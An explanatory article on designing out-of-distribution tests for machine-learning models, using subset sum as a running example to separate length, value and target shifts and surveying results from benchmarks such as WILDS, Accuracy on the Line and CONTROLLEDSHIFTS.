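# Designing out-of-distribution tests for learned models: separating changes in input length, value range and target range

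## What is an out-of-distribution test, and what are length, value and target shifts?

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs paired with correct answers, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match most of those answers. They then test it on inputs that the training did not include. The training distribution describes which inputs the process that generates the training examples can produce, and how often. The test distribution does the same for the test examples.

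Models are usually given an in-distribution test, in which the training and test examples come from the same distribution. The evaluator sets aside a random part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on the part set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good result on such a test as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover data from other distributions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test takes its examples from a different distribution to find out whether the model has learned a general rule or only patterns that happen to work on its training set.

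Much of the controlled work on OOD tests uses small algorithmic problems such as sorting, arithmetic or finding shortest paths. These problems are practical because a short program can generate as many examples as the evaluator wants and compute the right answer to each, whatever the length of the input or the size of the numbers.

### A running example: subset sum

Subset sum, one of these problems, is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a goal number. For the list 3, 5, 8, the answer is yes if the goal is 11, because 3 + 8 = 11, and no if the goal is 12, because the only possible sums are 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) tests a modified Transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) on eleven problems, including subset sum. The model receives a list and a goal and must output yes or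 no.

Suppose every training example has three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a goal from 1 to 12, all equally likely. If the order of the three numbers matters, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 12 = 12,000 different inputs. These inputs are the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that it can produce. For continuous quantities, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability.

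The support records what can occur and ignores how often. A test set that used the same 12,000 inputs but had a goal of 12 nine times out of ten would come from a different distribution with the same support. It would count as an OOD test, though a mild one. Length, value and target shifts usually go further and produce inputs that training could never have contained. Here is the tiny case again, with one thing changed at a time:

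| What changes | List | Goal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 5, 8 | 11 | Yes (3 + 8) |
| Length only | 3, 5, 8, 1, 6, 10 | 11 | Yes (3 + 8, 5 + 6 or 1 + 10) |
| Values only | 13, 15, 18 | 11 | No (every number exceeds the goal) |
| Goal only | 3, 5, 8 | 16 | Yes (3 + 5 + 8) |

In a length shift, the test inputs have more elements than the training inputs, but each element still comes from the same range. Hashemi and colleagues, for instance, train on lists of 8 numbers and run their length tests for subset sum on lists of 64. In a value shift, the number of elements stays the same, but their values fall outside the training range. The last row shows a target shift, where the goal number is beyond any in training.

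When the evaluator changes one property in this table, others change too. Raising the values without changing the goal makes the question trivial, because every number on the list is too large to use. Lengthening the list gives three ways to reach 11 instead of one. These additional changes are called induced shifts, and they cause much of the difficulty in interpreting OOD results.

### OOD risk

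To put a number on performance, an evaluator needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each answer. For a yes/no problem the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, define the OOD risk of a model *h* as its expected loss under the test distribution:

$$R_{D_{\text{test}}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

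Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and ℓ the loss. The evaluator cannot average over the whole distribution, so they generate *n* test examples and take the mean loss, which is called the empirical OOD risk. A model that gets 140 out of 1,000 test lists wrong has an empirical OOD risk of 0.14 under the simple loss.

The literature uses two standards for deciding whether a model generalizes. Back de Luca and colleagues ask for a low OOD risk, while Hashemi and colleagues ask for an OOD risk comparable to the in-distribution risk. A model that errs on 40% of in-distribution lists and 41% of OOD lists meets the second standard but not the first. Reporting both risks lets readers apply either standard. The formula places no condition on how far apart the two distributions are, so a test set that largely repeats the training range can produce a misleadingly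 low OOD risk.

### Two meanings of "target"

In most of machine learning, the target is the answer that the model must produce, also known as the label, but in subset sum it is the number that a subset of the list must add up to, which is part of the input. Both senses can apply to the coin-change problem, which is also in the Hashemi suite. There, the task is to find the fewest coins that make a given amount from given denominations. With coins of 1 and 5 and an amount of 11, "target" could mean the amount, 11, or the answer, 3 (5 + 5 + 1). An evaluator who reports a target shift could therefore mean larger amounts or larger coin counts.

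It is safer to use "goal number" for a target that the model receives as part of its input, and "output range" for the range of correct answers it must produce. A target shift can then be a change in either, as long as the writer specifies which. In subset sum, only the goal number can move out of range, because the output is always yes or no. The base rate, which is the share of examples whose answer is yes, can still change a great deal.

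"Target" also has a third, unrelated usage. Work on distribution shift, such as Chen and Xia's, often calls the training distribution the "source domain" and the test distribution the "target domain".

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts differently, by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers has changed. This distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) is the distribution of answers for a given input.

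In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night, when pedestrians look different but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) writes this condition as equality of p(x | y) across the two domains. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

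The meaning of "label shift" varies between fields. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a broad taxonomy of tests for language models, uses it for what most others call concept shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

All three changes in the subset-sum table are covariate shifts. The inputs (lists and goals) differ from those in training, but the rule that maps them to yes or no is the same. These changes are not label shifts in the usual sense, even when the proportion of yes answers changes, because the inputs with the answer yes also differ in kind from those in training.

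Whether a change in the goal number is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on whether the model receives the goal as input. If the model receives only the list, and the training labels are computed for a goal of 11 and the test labels for a goal of 12, then the list 3, 5, 8 has the answer yes in training and no in the test. This is concept shift, and no model could be expected to cope with it. If the goal number is part of the input, the labels no longer conflict, and the test applies the same rule to unfamiliar inputs. The NLP taxonomy describes the same method for text: adding an indicator of the domain or task to the input turns conflicting labels into a covariate shift.

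### Why a fixed rule narrows the possible causes

With ordinary data, an evaluator who sees a model fail on new inputs can always wonder whether the world has changed. Chen and Xia show that the problem goes deeper than missing information. Training data determine p(y | x) only on the support of the training distribution. Outside it, any assignment of answers is equally compatible with the data, so the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when test inputs fall beyond the training support. The question "did the rule change?" is ill-posed exactly where an OOD test is most interesting. (Their own replacement measure compares the labels of nearby training and test inputs. It can therefore come out above zero even under a single fixed rule, and it is a different thing from concept shift in the plain sense used here.)

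Concept shift cannot occur in an algorithmic task such as subset sum, where the same rule determines the correct answer for every finite list and every goal, whether or not a model was trained on them. In Back de Luca and colleagues' formal definition of generalization to new values, one ground-truth function labels every input, so the training and test distributions can differ only in their inputs. If the model fails, either it did not learn the rule well enough to apply it to the new inputs, or the test is flawed.

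The second possibility is often overlooked. The input format may cut off large numbers, the program that computes the answers may contain a bug, or the answer key may stop following the rule. In addition to their length and value tests, Hashemi and colleagues run a test in which they randomly perturb some of the input numbers. According to their dataset description, the subset-sum label is computed from the unperturbed list. Suppose a perturbation turns 3, 5, 8 into 3, 5, 28. If the goal is 11, the correct answer is now no, but the key still has yes, so a model that applied the rule perfectly to its input would be marked wrong. The guarantee against concept shift holds only if the evaluator recomputes every answer from the input the model receives.

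### Interpolation and extrapolation

The older terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" are often used with these tests. In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) call a task interpolation when the domain of the test data lies inside the domain of the training data, and extrapolation when it does not. In their simplest demonstration, they generated 2,000 sine curves with various frequencies and phases and trained four kinds of neural network to continue a curve for 30 steps after seeing 30. One of them, a sequence-to-sequence model, had a root-mean-square error of 0.012 on held-out curves. When the researchers moved the same curves up by 1 and changed nothing else, its error rose to 1.242. The other three networks had errors between 1.088 and 1.554 on the shifted curves, so all four missed by more than the size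 of the shift. These were small networks from 2020, but the test is a very clean example of a value shift.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a rival, geometric definition. A new point counts as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. Almost no new points qualify once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the training set would need roughly 2^(d/2)/d points to enclose new ones, or about 11 trillion at d = 100. The three researchers conclude that being outside the hull predicts little about performance, since image classifiers work well anyway. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points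 do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data is a better indicator of accuracy than hull membership.

For tests on lists of numbers, the definition by domain is more useful because the evaluator chose the ranges and can check directly whether an input falls inside them. The hull is also of little use for a length shift, since a list of six numbers and a list of three are points in spaces of different dimension. Under the domain definition, a new list such as 2, 7, 9 with goal 11 is interpolation in the running example, and the three altered cases in the table are extrapolation.

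### Why a perfect in-distribution score is not enough

A faulty subset-sum program might treat every goal above 12 as 12 but otherwise work correctly. No training goal exceeds 12, so the program correctly answers all 12,000 inputs in the training support, and even an in-distribution test that covered all of them would not find the fault. The longer list and the larger values in the table don't expose it either, because both cases keep the goal at 11. With the list 3, 5, 8 and the goal 16, the program looks for a sum of 12, finds none and wrongly answers no.

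Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every binary string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings is correct on the entire training set but wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer valid string. This rule may also be shorter to write down than the real one, so a learner that favours simple explanations may choose it.

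They then looked for the effect in trained models. Two copies of the same six-layer Transformer learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One received the whole written-out computation at each step, and the other received only the current subproblem. On computations within the training length, their accuracies were identical in all three length bands, at 100%, 100% and 99.6%. On computations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the model that received only the subproblem scored 99.6% and the other scored 14.2%. Length here means the length of the executed computation, which can be long even when the written expression is short, so this shift is related to the length shift defined above but not the same. Like most of the controlled evidence on this subject, the result comes from small models trained from scratch on a synthetic task, and it doesn't establish a limit on what the leading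 AI systems of late 2026 can do. It does show that two models whose in-distribution scores agree to a tenth of a point can differ by 85 points on longer computations.

The two models differed in what they received, but D'Amour and colleagues found that models can behave differently without such a difference. They retrained models from vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent held-out performance but behaved differently on specially designed tests.

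A larger model does not help if the training data cannot distinguish between the candidate rules. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of true and fake news stories in which a publisher's style reveals whether a story is true. A pretrained Transformer ranked the stories almost perfectly in distribution. When style stopped being informative, the Transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision as a simple linear model did. No publisher in the collection had both true and false stories, so a rule based on style and a rule based on truth had the same training score.

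## How do evaluators decide which properties to shift?

Even a small input has many properties that an evaluator could change. For the subset-sum list 3, 5, 8 with the goal 11, these include the length of the list, the size of the numbers, the goal, the order of the list and the number of repeated elements. Evaluators have time to test only a few of these, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to handle every change. They usually choose a property for one of three reasons: the correct rule does not depend on it, it will change once people use the model, or they suspect the model uses it as a shortcut.

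### Properties that the rule ignores

A sorting procedure such as "take out the smallest remaining number and write it down" works for 8 numbers and for 8,000, so it is fair to change the input length when testing a model that is supposed to have learned to sort.

The same reasoning applies outside algorithmic tasks. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) test models that predict where a car will go next from recordings of real traffic. In one test, they delete the other road users that human annotators had not marked as influencing the car. Removing these "background agents" should leave the prediction unchanged.

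### Properties that deployment will change

A hospital that adopts a tumour-detection model may stain and scan tissue differently from the hospitals that supplied the training images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets built around changes of this kind. Its tumour dataset has images from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that is absent from training.

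When evaluators choose a shift to match deployment, the relation between inputs and correct answers may change as well. Ecologists use measurement towers to record how much water and carbon an ecosystem exchanges with the air, but most towers stand in North America and Europe. They train models on the tower data to estimate the exchange in places without towers. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by withholding some towers from training. The models' inputs do not fully record soil and undergrowth, which affect the exchange, so two sites with identical inputs can have different correct answers.

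This ground gives little guidance for small algorithmic tasks, since nobody deploys a small network to add up three numbers.

### Properties tied to a suspected shortcut

In the running example, with three numbers from 1 to 10 and a goal from 1 to 12, a model could answer yes exactly when the goal appears in the list. This shortcut is right on at least 82% of the 12,000 possible inputs. It fails only when the goal is missing from the list but two or three of the numbers add up to it.

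An evaluator who suspects that a model only checks whether the goal appears in the list can build a test set in which the goal never appears and half of the correct answers are yes. A model that uses this shortcut will always answer no and score 50%. Every input, such as 3, 5, 8 with goal 11, still lies within the training support, so a test can detect a shortcut by changing only how often different inputs occur.

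*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a severe case of the effect in a synthetic task where each example has a shape and a colour. The label is based on the shape, but the colour agrees with the label with probability *p* in training and 1 − *p* in the test. At *p* = 0.98, a standard model's accuracy fell from nearly 99% in training to about 14% in the test, while a model that used only the shape scored near 85% on both. A rule based on colour alone would score 2% in the test, so the standard model had relied mostly on colour.

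Shape alone gives only about 85% accuracy, so colour was the better evidence during training. The test then reverses the link between colour and label, so the same combination of shape and colour tends to have a different label. This concept shift is a weakness of the design. The subset-sum test avoids it because its rule is fixed.

In language models, the suspected shortcut often involves wording. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) investigates whether models associate a prompt's grammatical template with a subject area. It compares prompts that keep the familiar pairing of template and subject with prompts that break it, and treats a large drop in performance on the mismatched prompts as one sign of the shortcut.

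A model could also learn to resist the particular shortcuts in a test without becoming more robust in general. To guard against this, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assigns each type of misleading correlation to either training or test in its experiments on models that process images and text. Training on more types raised accuracy on the unseen types but lowered it on ordinary images without misleading correlations. A score on shortcut-breaking examples is therefore hard to interpret without the score on ordinary ones.

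All of these tests depend on the evaluator's imagination, and a shortcut that nobody suspects goes untested.

### Turning a property into a split

Once evaluators have chosen a property, they must decide which examples go into training and which into the test. Navarro and colleagues do this with two functions. A characterization function *c* measures the property in each example. A splitting function *f* compares that measurement with the measurements for the whole collection and assigns the example to a SEEN part, for training and validation, or an UNSEEN part, for the test. Usually *f* withholds a tail of the distribution, such as the examples with the highest measurements. Evaluators can change either function without changing the other.

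The choice of *c* affects whether the test includes values that are new to the model. In the running example, there are 1,000 possible ordered lists. If *c* is the largest number in the list and *f* withholds every list that contains a 10, the test set has 271 lists and the training set contains no 10s. If *c* is the list's total and *f* withholds totals of 22 or more, the test set has 165 lists, but the model still sees every number from 1 to 10 in training (the list 10, 1, 1 totals only 12). Only the first split tests the model on a number it has not seen, though an evaluator could loosely describe both as tests on larger numbers. The function *c* can also measure the correct answer, as in tests that withhold molecules with extreme property values.

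Navarro and colleagues apply the method to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each split uses 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A control split, UNIFORM, assigns scenes at random. The table shows the average change in error from validation to test for five models. Each model predicts six possible paths, and the position error is the distance between the car's true final position and the nearest of the six predicted endpoints.

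| Split | Property measured | Scenes withheld for the test | Change in position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM | None | Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BACKGROUNDAGENTS | Number of background agents | Highest 15%, with those agents removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EGOSAFESHIFT | Safety relevance for the car | Highest 15% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| ENVIRONMENTS | Structure of the road map | Most distinct groups of maps | +13.0% | −5.4% |

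All three shifts raised the position error, but only one raised the collision rate, which is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes too close to another road user. That rate rose by a quarter when the dangerous scenes were withheld and fell in the other two splits. If the researchers had run only one test, their view of the models' safety would have depended on which one they chose.

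The simplest of the five models receives only the car's own past movement, so removing background agents cannot affect it. Its position error on the BACKGROUNDAGENTS test still rose by 12%, compared with 21% to 27% for the other four. The cars in the busiest scenes must therefore move in ways that are less familiar or harder to predict, which probably also explains part of the other models' increase. The test changes both the kind of scene and the presence of background agents. Running the models on the same withheld scenes with and without those agents would separate the two effects.

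The ENVIRONMENTS split has the opposite complication, because the withheld maps are mostly long, straight roads that require less manoeuvring. The simplest model's position error fell by 5%, while the errors of the other four rose by 8% to 37%. An unfamiliar test set can thus be easier in some respects than the training data, so the change in error can understate how much the shift harms performance.

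The researchers also summarize their results with two scores. The quality score compares a model's errors with those of the simplest model, and the stability score compares them with the same model's errors under the random split. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite order. The simplest model, which had little accuracy to lose, was the most stable. Because the researchers trained each model only once per split, small differences in these scores could be due to chance.

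To check that the tests are distinct, the evaluators report the overlap between each pair of test sets, which is the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in either. For most pairs the overlap is 8% or 9%, about what two independent random samples of 15% of the scenes would give (0.0225 / 0.2775, or about 8%). The overlap between the busiest scenes and the most safety-relevant scenes is only 1%, far below chance, so these two properties are not independent, and withholding the high end of one changes the distribution of the other.

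### Synthetic generators and natural shifts

An evaluator who splits an existing dataset can withhold only what the dataset already contains. A synthetic generator, such as a program that writes subset-sum problems, removes this limit and lets the evaluator change one setting while holding the others fixed.

In benchmarks of natural shifts, the world decides what changes. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. If *P*_d is the distribution of examples in domain *d* and *q*_d its share of the data, the whole distribution is

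$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d$$

Some of their tests use domains that are absent from training. Others keep the same domains but change the shares, and usually score a model on the domain where it does worst. The benchmark covers animals photographed by automatic cameras, satellite images, product reviews, computer code and more. All ten datasets showed a drop:

| Task | In-distribution score | OOD score |
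|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Wheat-head detection, new regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

We can't tell from these drops how often natural shifts cause harm, because the researchers included a dataset only if it showed a large drop, was relevant to real use, and had training data varied enough to make the problem solvable. They examined several other datasets, including Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses split by user and by time, but left them out because performance barely fell.

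Natural shifts also leave the cause of a drop in score uncertain. Wheat fields in Europe and North America differ in plant variety, lighting and growing conditions, so a lower score on the North American images could come from any of these differences. The North American images might also be harder for every model, including one trained on them, since wheat heads are difficult to tell apart when they grow close together.

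To separate the effect of a shift from a difference in test difficulty, Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. One model trains on the original distribution and another on the test distribution, and the difference between their results measures the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues could not do this in full for any of their datasets, because they had too few labelled examples from the test domains. Where possible, they trained the comparison model on a mixture of both distributions, as they did for wheat. The full comparison is easy when a generator produces the data. An evaluator who tests on lists of 64 numbers can train a second model on lists of that length. If that model also fails, this kind of model has difficulty with long lists themselves, not only with the change in length.

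Success on synthetic shifts may not carry over to the changes that occur in practice. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand artificially corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and that a method that helps on a standard image collection can harm performance on satellite images. This matters a great deal if someone uses results from generated lists to predict how the same type of model will behave in a hospital, but less if the purpose is to find out whether a model has learned to add, because the generated lists are then the task itself.

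### How far does a split move the data?

The name of a split gives little idea of how much its test data differ from its training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the image benchmark NICO++ introduced measures of covariate and concept shift, which showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Fries and colleagues measure both kinds of shift for three splits of records from 207 tower sites. The first split trains on the years up to 2018 and tests on later years at the same sites. The second withholds 40 random sites, and the third withholds the 40 sites with the highest average temperature.

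The evaluators measure the change in the inputs by training a classifier to tell training records from test records. If the two sets are alike, its accuracy can be no better than 50%, and a higher accuracy means a larger shift. The shift was smallest for later years, larger for random sites and largest for hot sites.

Measuring the change in the relation between inputs and answers takes more work, because a model may do badly in the test simply because unfamiliar inputs are more common there. Fries and colleagues correct for this as follows:

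1. They train a prediction model on the training data and record its error on training records that it has not seen.
2. For each test record *x*, the classifier estimates the probability *s*(*x*) that the record belongs to the test set.
3. They give the record the weight (1 − *s*(*x*)) / *s*(*x*), so records that resemble the training data count for more. A record with *s* = 0.75 has a weight of one third, and a record with *s* = 0.5 has a weight of 1.
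4. They discard test records with *s* of 0.9 or more, because the training set has almost nothing comparable.
5. They compare the weighted test error with the training error from step 1.

If the relation had stayed the same, the two errors should be about equal. The table shows how much higher the weighted test error was, in percent, for each of the three quantities the models predict.

| Split | Water loss | Carbon uptake | Net carbon exchange |
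|---|---|---|---|
| Later years, same sites | 14.07% | 13.51% | 9.05% |
| Random new sites | 7.51% | 16.55% | 9.23% |
| Hottest sites | 21.05% | 2.40% | 3.22% |

Inputs change least in the later-years split, but the relation changes considerably for all three quantities. Inputs change most at the hottest sites, but the relation for carbon uptake seems to have changed very little there. A single ranking from mild to severe would hide this difference, and the two kinds of change need different remedies. More varied training inputs could help with unfamiliar weather, but they cannot supply the soil information missing from the inputs.

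The figures for the hottest sites need some caution because they describe only the conditions that the training and test data share. The method discards the records that are most clearly new. The figures also depend on how the shared conditions are weighted. A different weighting raised the figure for carbon uptake from 2.40% to 8.00%.

In an algorithmic task, the rule stays the same, so an evaluator needs to measure only the change in inputs. A classifier trained to tell training inputs from test inputs is of limited use for this when the test ranges lie entirely outside the training ranges. If every training list has 8 numbers, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy whether the test lists have 9 numbers or 64. The lengths and value ranges themselves then better describe how far the test inputs are from the training inputs.

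### Is one OOD test enough?

Each additional test takes time, so evaluators would benefit if one result could predict many others. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), an influential paper, suggested that this might be possible. It evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on pairs of in-distribution and OOD test sets, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

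Before plotting, they converted the accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches out the differences near 100%. *R*² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test | *R*² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
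| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2 (a new collection made in the same way) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | ImageNet-V2 (a new collection made in the same way) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Most models lost a predictable amount of accuracy in the OOD test. Changing a model's size, training length or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

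Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical case in which such a line must appear. There are two equally common classes in *d* dimensions, centred at +μ and −μ, each with spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of size β in a random direction and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

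The right-hand side is the greatest distance from a line with slope α/γ, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the models chooses a direction to hurt their performance, the line can disappear. An evaluator who designs a test around a suspected shortcut does something similar, so this theory gives no reason to expect a line there.

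If OOD accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy under every shift, evaluators could rank models by in-distribution accuracy without an OOD test. Testing a few models on each shift would be enough to fit the line and estimate how much accuracy the others would lose.

But the same study found exceptions. On the tumour images, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an *R*² of only 0.44, but *R*² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Researchers have also reported that the line does not appear in algorithmic tasks.

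Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), with over 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of image datasets. For some pairs, OOD accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy. For others, models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, all the models failed the OOD test, or there was no clear pattern. The researchers never saw a trend of OOD accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose, so improving in-distribution accuracy remained a sensible strategy. But an evaluator cannot assume a linear relationship for a new shift without testing several models on it.

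Wenzel and colleagues also looked for the best predictor of accuracy on an OOD dataset. In-distribution accuracy predicted it well, but average accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task was a better predictor and added information that in-distribution accuracy lacked. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little, so they advise against using corruptions as a substitute for real OOD data. The results favour several OOD tests over one, although they also suggest that performance on some shifts can help predict performance on others.

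Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined that last possibility in language models and found less orderly results. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on small samples of either SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing. They then tested each model on the other seven datasets in a group of eight. Three of these are adversarial, including HANS, which targets three simple heuristics, and PAWS, which contains misleading paraphrases.

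The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Chance is 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who used only MNLI would conclude that OPT generalizes well, but on PAWS it does no better than guessing. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but trails it by 20 points on PAWS.

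The researchers then asked whether a model that improves on one OOD test during training also improves on another. A plain correlation would be misleading, because both scores tend to rise as the model gets better at the task in general. They therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part that in-distribution accuracy can explain. At each checkpoint *t*, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, they measured the in-distribution accuracy and the accuracy on every OOD dataset *d*. For each dataset they fitted a curve *f*^d that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and calculated the residual:

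$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$$

Suppose the curves predict that a checkpoint will score 70% on one OOD test and 60% on another, and it scores 74% and 57%. The residuals are +4 and −3 points. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two series of residuals across all checkpoints. It is positive if checkpoints that beat the prediction on one test tend to beat it on the other, and negative if they tend to fall short on the other.

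Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the correlations between tests. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not have stronger correlations, and neither training dataset produced consistently stronger ones.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. When a model's accuracy stays near 50%, as OPT's does on PAWS, its residuals mostly reflect chance, so their correlations with other results mean little. The study also covers only one task, its models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the test data was in the models' training data. But even without the correlations, the accuracies in the table are enough to show that one OOD result can be a poor predictor of another.

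The studies' findings are compatible because they address different questions. Miller and colleagues compare many models to measure how well in-distribution accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues follow individual models through training, remove the part of OOD accuracy that in-distribution accuracy predicts, and examine what the OOD tests still have in common. Wenzel and colleagues find something in common, but they compare many image models and average over several datasets, which reduces the effect of each dataset's peculiarities. Evaluators therefore need to test several different shifts to claim that a model generalizes broadly, but a claim about one shift requires testing only that shift. For subset sum, this means testing length, values and the target separately, and also in combination if they will change together.

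One test per property may still be too few, because the result can depend on the size of the change. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with 64 programming problems and adds test problems at increasing distances from them. The nearest are the same problems in a different programming language. The next have a new story but the same solution, followed by different problems of the same type and then unrelated problems.

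Researchers compared ways of teaching the original problems to a model with 4 billion parameters. One method put the matching solved problem in the prompt as an example, and another trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct programs. The table compares the prompt method with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint that solved about as many of the original problems as the prompt method did.

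| Test problems | Solved example in the prompt | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 65% | 60% |
| New programming language | 57% | 54% |
| New story, same solution | 63% | 38% |
| Different problem, same type | 17% | 33% |
| Unrelated problem | 10% | 35% |

With a new story, the prompt method leads by 25 points. On unrelated problems it trails by 25 points and does worse than the untrained model, which solves 22%. If an evaluator had run only one OOD test, their choice of winner would have depended on how far that test was from the training data. Evaluators can easily avoid this problem with generated lists, because once they have written a test for lists of 16 numbers, they can produce the tests for 32 and 64 by changing one setting.

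## How is a test on longer inputs built, and what else changes with length?

To build a length test, an evaluator fixes the generator's value range, trains the model on inputs of up to N elements and tests it on longer ones. For subset sum, every list could use numbers from 1 to 10, with up to 8 numbers per list in training and 16, 32 or 64 in testing.

The generator should pick a length first and then fill in the elements. If it drew evenly from all possible lists of up to 8 numbers, 90% of the training lists would have 8, because each extra position multiplies the number of possible lists by ten. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw the length evenly from a chosen range, so the model sees short and long examples equally often.

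Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, use this design for binary addition. They train models to add two numbers of fewer than 20 digits and test them on lengths from 20 to 60 digits in steps of 5. Every digit is 0 or 1, so longer inputs contain no unfamiliar symbols.

### Why the test needs several length bins

With a separate score for each length, readers can see where performance breaks down. Yang and colleagues, whose two models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, drew on a pool of 500,000 expressions and trained only on those whose computation took at most 595 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes). They then grouped the longer computations by multiples of that limit:

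| Length relative to the training limit | Model that sees only the current subproblem | Model that sees the whole computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
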